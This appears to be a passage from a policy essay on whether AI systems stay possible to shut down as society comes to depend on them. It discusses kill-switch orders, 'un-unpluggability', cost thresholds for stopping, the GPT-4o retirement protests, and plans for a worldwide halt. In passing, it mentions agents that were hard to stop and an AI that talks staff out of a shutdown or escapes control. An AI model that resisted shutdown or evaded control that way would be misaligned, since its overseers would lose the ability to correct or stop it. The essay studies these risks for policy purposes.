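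Wrongful stops can also do lasting damage that later review does not repair. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the U.S. Interior Department banned deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the ban because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then replaced the ban with another that had the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, permits for deepwater wells fell by about 71 percent, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, although the spill may explain part of this.

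Requiring a judge's approval before every stop would prevent some of these mistakes, but it would be too slow for an agent that can do damage in minutes. The bill is therefore right to make the company stop first and contest the order afterward. This would be easier to accept if an order lapsed after three days unless the agency presented new evidence. A mistaken order would then disrupt the company and its customers for three days, and the agency would have a reason to start testing the claim immediately.

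## Whether shutdown stays feasible as dependence grows

A shutdown order is useful only if people can carry it out and live with the result. Researchers disagree about how long both conditions will hold as AI spreads through companies and public services. Some think people will always be able to cut the power, because powerful AI runs in large data centers that need electricity. Others expect AI activity to spread until no single switch can stop it, or expect people to keep the ability to shut it down but never use it. Still others think the outcome depends on what people choose to do, and want governments to build the means for a worldwide halt while that is still fairly easy.

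### Why pulling the plug works today

The strongest AI models run on thousands of specialized chips, in data centers that can use as much electricity as a town. These data centers are hard to hide, and their operators can disconnect them. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that control over electricity is most useful where dangerous activity depends on "large, concentrated, visible, permissioned infrastructure", such as training runs for the most advanced models.

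Vermeer's view that a local cutoff is technically trivial applies to these sites, and events so far support it. OpenAI needed several attempts to stop its agents in July 2026, but it succeeded with ordinary measures on its own computers. Nobody has yet had to consider Vermeer's last-resort options for an AI that has spread worldwide.

However, the argument is about the most advanced AI, and less advanced systems can also be dangerous. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expects in *d/acc* (2025) that whatever takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. If this rule of thumb is roughly right, a model that can carry out a devastating cyberattack may need a data center at first but only a personal computer a few years later. It would then no longer be easy to unplug, even though the newest models still would be.

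A harmful system that kept working after every data center known to host it had lost power would cast serious doubt on the plug argument. The forgotten model version that OpenAI found on July 29 was a mild warning, but it doesn't refute the argument, because it was on the company's own machines and stopped once staff found it.

### Activity that outgrows the plug

Officials at the British Foreign Office once asked the researcher Oliver Sourbut whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. He answers in his essay *Can't we just unplug it?*, which describes six properties that make a system hard to unplug, a quality he calls "un-unpluggability". The examples in the table are not his.

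| Property | Why the system is hard to stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | It does harm before anyone can react | Knight Capital's trading software |
| Imperceptibility | People notice its power or its harmful effects too late | The agents' messages that OpenAI's staff saw in June 2026 but did not think worth stopping |
| Robustness | No single failure stops it | A cloud service that moves to another region |
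| Dependence | Other valuable things fail with it | Fraud scoring for card payments |
| Defense | It can deter or defeat attempts to stop it | An agent that talks staff out of a shutdown |
| Expansionism | It spreads faster than people can remove it | A computer worm |

Any one of these can be enough. Sourbut expects developers to build in speed, robustness and dependence as long as they compete for customers. Software engineers already plan for someone pulling the power supply, because a good service should survive it. Sourbut thinks the other three properties are more likely to come later, from systems that understand their own situation, unless mistakes or malice produce them sooner.

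Dependence differs from the other five because the switch still works. But using it takes something from people, perhaps a livelihood or a comfort, which gives them a reason to object. Sourbut therefore asks who the "we" is that intends to unplug the system.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out three assumptions behind the off-switch argument: people recognize the danger in time, the danger comes from components they can reach, and stopping those components doesn't create a greater hazard. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that all three can hold for a model on known machines. The assumptions are less likely to hold when the model is one part of a larger process.

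Suppose one company's AI forecasts demand for a chain of supermarkets, another company's AI orders the stock, and a third company's AI plans the deliveries. If the forecasts go wrong, someone can switch off the forecasting model in seconds, but the ordering system may keep using the last forecasts it received, and trucks already on the road will deliver food the stores don't need. Stopping all three systems would end the problem, but the stores would soon run out of stock.

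Backup systems can make it easier or harder to stop a system in such a process. An independent backup keeps food coming while a faulty ordering system is off, but operators also have to find and stop any backup that is a copy of the faulty system.

Sienicki and Sienicki think that isolation, monitoring and agreed shutdown procedures can keep such networks stoppable. They list six factors that determine whether people can intervene, including dependence and independent fallbacks, but say that the list is not a measuring instrument. Their paper explains how a process could grow beyond people's ability to shut it down, but doesn't show that any AI process has done so. In contrast, the Pentagon succeeded in removing Claude, although it took about seven months.

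The more modest claim, that dependence makes shutdown more disruptive, has better support. Disconnection drills could test it. If hospitals and banks used much more AI every year but still maintained the same service whenever they disconnected it, dependence would not be having the expected effect.

### What dependence does to the decision

A stop should be ordered only when the probability of disaster is above *C*/*H*, the cost of stopping divided by the harm the stop would prevent. Dependence raises *C*, so for a given *H* the required probability rises in proportion.

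Suppose a system that manages payments and deliveries could cause a disaster costing $100 billion. While few companies use it, stopping it costs $1 billion, so a stop is justified if the probability of disaster is above 1 percent. Years later much of the economy relies on the system and stopping it costs $20 billion, so the probability has to be above 20 percent. The system is no safer and the switch works just as well, but at any risk between 1 and 20 percent the people in charge now have a good argument for leaving it on.

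A fallback reduces *C*. If stopping would cost *D* without a fallback, and the fallback prevents a share *f* of that loss, then

*C* = *D* × (1 − *f*)

| Cost of stopping without a fallback | Share of the loss that the fallback prevents | Remaining cost | Probability that justifies a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | None | $1 billion | 1% |
| $20 billion | None | $20 billion | 20% |
| $20 billion | 75% | $5 billion | 5% |
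| $20 billion | 95% | $1 billion | 1% |

When dependence has grown twentyfold, the fallback has to prevent 95 percent of the loss from a shutdown to bring the threshold back to where it started. Few services will manage that, but a partial fallback is still valuable. Suppose an alarm comes with a 10 percent chance of disaster. Without a fallback, the best choice is to leave the system running and accept an expected loss of $10 billion. With the 75 percent fallback, stopping costs $5 billion, which is $5 billion less. If such an alarm came once in ten years, keeping the fallback ready would be worth up to $500 million a year.

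One good objection to this use of the rule is that a system more people depend on can usually do more damage too. If *H* also grew twentyfold, to $2 trillion, the threshold would still be 1 percent. Dependence raises the threshold only when the cost of stopping grows faster than the harm the system could do. That is plausible for an AI that takes over more routine work without gaining new powers, but less so for an agent that gets access to more accounts and machines each year. For such an agent, *H* may grow faster than *C*, which would strengthen the case for stopping it at the first sign of trouble.

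The rule treats all losses as sums of money, although people can make up for a month of late deliveries but not for deaths. If the possible disaster would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year, then a stop that costs $20 billion makes sense when the probability of disaster is above 0.02 percent. Human extinction has no sensible price, and calling it infinitely bad would justify stopping any system with the faintest chance of causing it, which is useless as guidance. For dangers of this size, the cost of stopping hardly matters, and people disagree mainly about whether the probability is one in ten or one in a billion. Stopping a system can also do permanent harm, for instance if patients die because a hospital relied on it.

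The calculation also leaves out delay. Investigators usually want more evidence before an expensive stop, but harm may continue while they look for it. Suppose the probability that the alarm is true rises from 10 percent on Monday to 30 percent on Wednesday, but half of the $100 billion in harm would already be done by then if it is true. A stop would prevent an expected 0.1 × $100 billion = $10 billion of harm on Monday, or 0.3 × $50 billion = $15 billion on Wednesday. Both amounts are below the $20 billion cost of stopping, so a stop isn't justified on either day, even though the probability has tripled. With the 75 percent fallback, a stop is justified on Monday.

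Finally, the rule adds up everyone's gains and losses, while the person who decides counts mainly their own. A company that would lose $2 billion by stopping, and would have to pay for only $5 billion of the harm, will wait until the probability of harm is above 40 percent, twice the threshold for society as a whole. An official who would be blamed for a disaster but loses nothing when businesses close may stop a system too early. Users, who lose the service, often have no say in the decision.

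### The users who brought back GPT-4o

In August 2025, ChatGPT users got a model shutdown reversed, although they had no say in the original decision. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the default model for 451 days, with GPT-5, and most users lost access to the older model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) recounts that thousands of people protested within hours and that OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

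Lai examined 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o during those days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described relying on it, for example for work. This fits Sourbut's expectation that early pressure against unplugging AI would come perhaps as much from emotional dependence as from economic dependence. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and a hashtag like that attracts the most attached users. Lai also argues that taking away people's choice turned private complaints into a collective protest, but the posts can show only that the two happened together.

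*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. This can happen even if the model itself does not resist shutdown.

OpenAI tried again six months later, giving about two weeks' notice before removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026 (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Users protested again (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, in Fortune), but this time the company did not give in. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* explains that newer models let users adjust their warmth and style, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That was probably still hundreds of thousands of people, and the share was low partly because the model had come back only for paying users.

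Stopping GPT-4o was less disruptive at the second attempt than at the first, because most people had moved to something else. The case shows users resisting a shutdown and how a company can reduce that resistance, which takes more than a technically better successor. Wu concludes from 61,846 posts that users do not necessarily see a new version as a replacement for the old one. How much of the loss a fallback prevents therefore depends on what people do with a system, and can't be determined from a benchmark.

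This was a very mild test. OpenAI withdrew the model as part of a product change, not because of an emergency, so it could wait six months. People might discover a dangerous flaw in a model while it is still the default and almost everyone uses it. GPT-4o also didn't stop running in February. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* notes that developers could still use it through the company's programming interface.

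### Keeping the plug but never pulling it

Vermeer doubts that anyone would use a local kill switch. He told Hall that even in a simple case, "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", because a shutdown would disrupt operations and put the operator at a competitive disadvantage.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest account of how such incentives could develop. They cover people's influence over society in general, of which the ability to shut AI down is only one part. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60 percent of national output goes to pay for labor, and workers spend that money on what they want. Governments need taxpayers, as well as officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders.

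As AI takes over the work, this need weakens. Companies that keep strict human oversight lose business to those that don't, and countries that restrict AI fall behind their rivals. The companies that profit can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes restrictions harder to pass. All of this can happen without any AI seeking power or anyone planning it.

Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over, well before it does. If students think that AI will soon read medical scans, fewer of them will train as radiologists. A hospital could then have too few radiologists to fall back on while the AI is still too unreliable to work without them. Shutting down the AI would therefore do more harm even before its benefits have fully arrived.

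Competition also makes it less effective for a single company to stop, because its customers may move to a rival with a similar system. The company then loses their business and prevents little of the harm. A government can bind all the companies in its country, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value people give up under a restriction, the stronger the incentive to get around it. They therefore regard restrictions as stopgaps whose success depends on international coordination.

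Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe many effects that reinforce each other and hardly any that counteract them, as if people would watch their own decline without reacting. Disruptive technology has provoked organized resistance before, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organizing. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, so the loss of influence need not be global.

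The objection shows that people will react, but not that they will succeed. Jedlička concedes that the machine breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. Kulveit and colleagues answer the point about different paths by arguing that if only some countries restrict AI, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. Organized people also do not always want a shutdown. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and income depend on AI and who defend it. The campaign for GPT-4o was a small example of people organizing to keep a system on, though mostly for reasons other than jobs or income.

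A better example of effective opposition came in July 2026, when New York became the first state to pause construction of data centers that use 50 megawatts or more, according to Ars Technica's *New York bans data center construction for a year, rattling AI industry* (2026). The pause restricts a powerful industry, but the public concern behind calls for such measures across the country is mostly about pollution, electricity prices and water. The pause also doesn't shut down any data centers already running. Rejecting a building that nobody uses yet is politically easier than closing one that runs a hospital's software.

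Repeated shutdowns for safety reasons would be evidence against the claim that people won't shut AI systems down, if those shutdowns caused real losses and rivals did not simply take over the business. The events of 2026 are weak evidence of this kind. OpenAI stopped all work related to its main research model in July, but that model was not a product with customers to lose. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from paying customers, but only because a government ordered it to. If a company voluntarily withdrew a popular model for months, that would be much stronger evidence.

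A theory about such a gradual process is hard to refute with any single event, so Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money AI spends without supervision. If these figures rose for years while people continued to reverse AI decisions and withdraw faulty systems, the theory would look wrong. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene, but know of no concrete and plausible plan for doing so.

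### Building the means to halt

If shutting down AI systems becomes more disruptive every year, preparations should start now. Barnett and colleagues compare five plans for halting dangerous AI worldwide. All five require substantial control over computing power, by tracking chips, monitoring data centers or restricting chip manufacturing.

Two of the paper's own plans show how waiting makes control harder. In the "Last-minute Wake-up", governments act only after AI has become very advanced and has done serious harm. They have to deal with the emergency before they can start monitoring computing worldwide, possibly including the use of existing models. In the "Chip Production Moratorium", governments stop the production of advanced AI chips before the dangerous systems exist. The paper said in 2025 that computing power for AI was expected to grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by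 2030, so the moratorium achieves less the later it starts.

The threshold makes acting early appealing. Nobody depends on a chip that does not exist yet, so a moratorium would disrupt far less than a shutdown, though the world would still give up whatever good the missing chips could have done. Barnett and colleagues accept that a halt would delay some benefits and greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but they argue that regulating dangerous AI after its release would take much more intrusive measures, if it were possible at all. They also find that most of the plans rely on some measures that lack even a working prototype, which is a reason for caution about how soon any of this could work.

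If liability rules for damage done by AI proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years, to give people time to prepare defenses against cyberattacks, engineered diseases and manipulation. Under his proposal, industrial AI chips would need new signatures every week from three international bodies to keep running, and at least one of those bodies would have no military ties. The signatures would be the same for every chip, so the bodies could not allow one to run without allowing them all. Consumer devices would be exempt.

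He favors this design because the ability to pause does developers little harm until someone uses it, and because a rule that applies to every chip makes it difficult to exempt armies, which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe with very advanced AI. He also argues that even a tenfold cut might decide a fast contest between people and an AI that had escaped their control. In December 2025 he contrasted his plan with Senator Bernie Sanders' proposal to pause the construction of large data centers. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025), he thought preparing for a deep cut at a critical moment was more effective than slowing down immediately.

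The design has two weaknesses that Buterin does not discuss. First, the rule that prevents an exemption for armies also prevents one for hospitals, so essential services would have to manage on consumer hardware or without AI, possibly for two years. Second, once many of these services depend on industrial chips, a stop would be so disruptive that the bodies would need overwhelming evidence to order it. The proposal therefore works only if those services keep fallbacks.

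The other weakness is accidental or malicious stops. All three signatures have to arrive, so any one of the bodies can halt the world's AI by doing nothing. Suppose each of them misses a signature by mistake once in a thousand weeks. They have to produce 3 × 52 = 156 signatures a year, and the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − 0.999^156 ≈ 14%

A grace period of a few weeks would prevent most of these accidents, but it would also delay a real halt, as a longer chip license would. It would not help against a body that withholds its signature to get something it wants.

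Buterin calls the plan a stopgap because dangerous AI would eventually run on the exempt consumer devices, which he estimates might take about five years. The halt would help only if people used that time to prepare.

Support for some kind of halt has grown in the industry. Hall reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in AI, that his rivals Elon Musk and Sam Altman quickly backed him, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark suggested mandatory kill switches. But the AI Kill Switch Act covers one company at a time, and no government has adopted anything like the worldwide measures that Barnett and colleagues or Buterin describe.

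The view that people can choose to keep shutdown feasible would look mistaken if governments seriously tried and still could not account for most of the world's AI chips, or if dangerous models were already running on hardware that no plan covers. It would also be wrong if the means to halt AI systems existed and a clear warning came, but the responsible bodies kept approving the systems' operation because a halt would take down too many services. Governments could test for this last problem before an emergency by scheduling a one-hour halt in one region, warning hospitals and banks in advance, and lengthening the halt each year. If officials kept canceling the exercise because it would be too disruptive, that would show that shutdown was no longer usable in practice.
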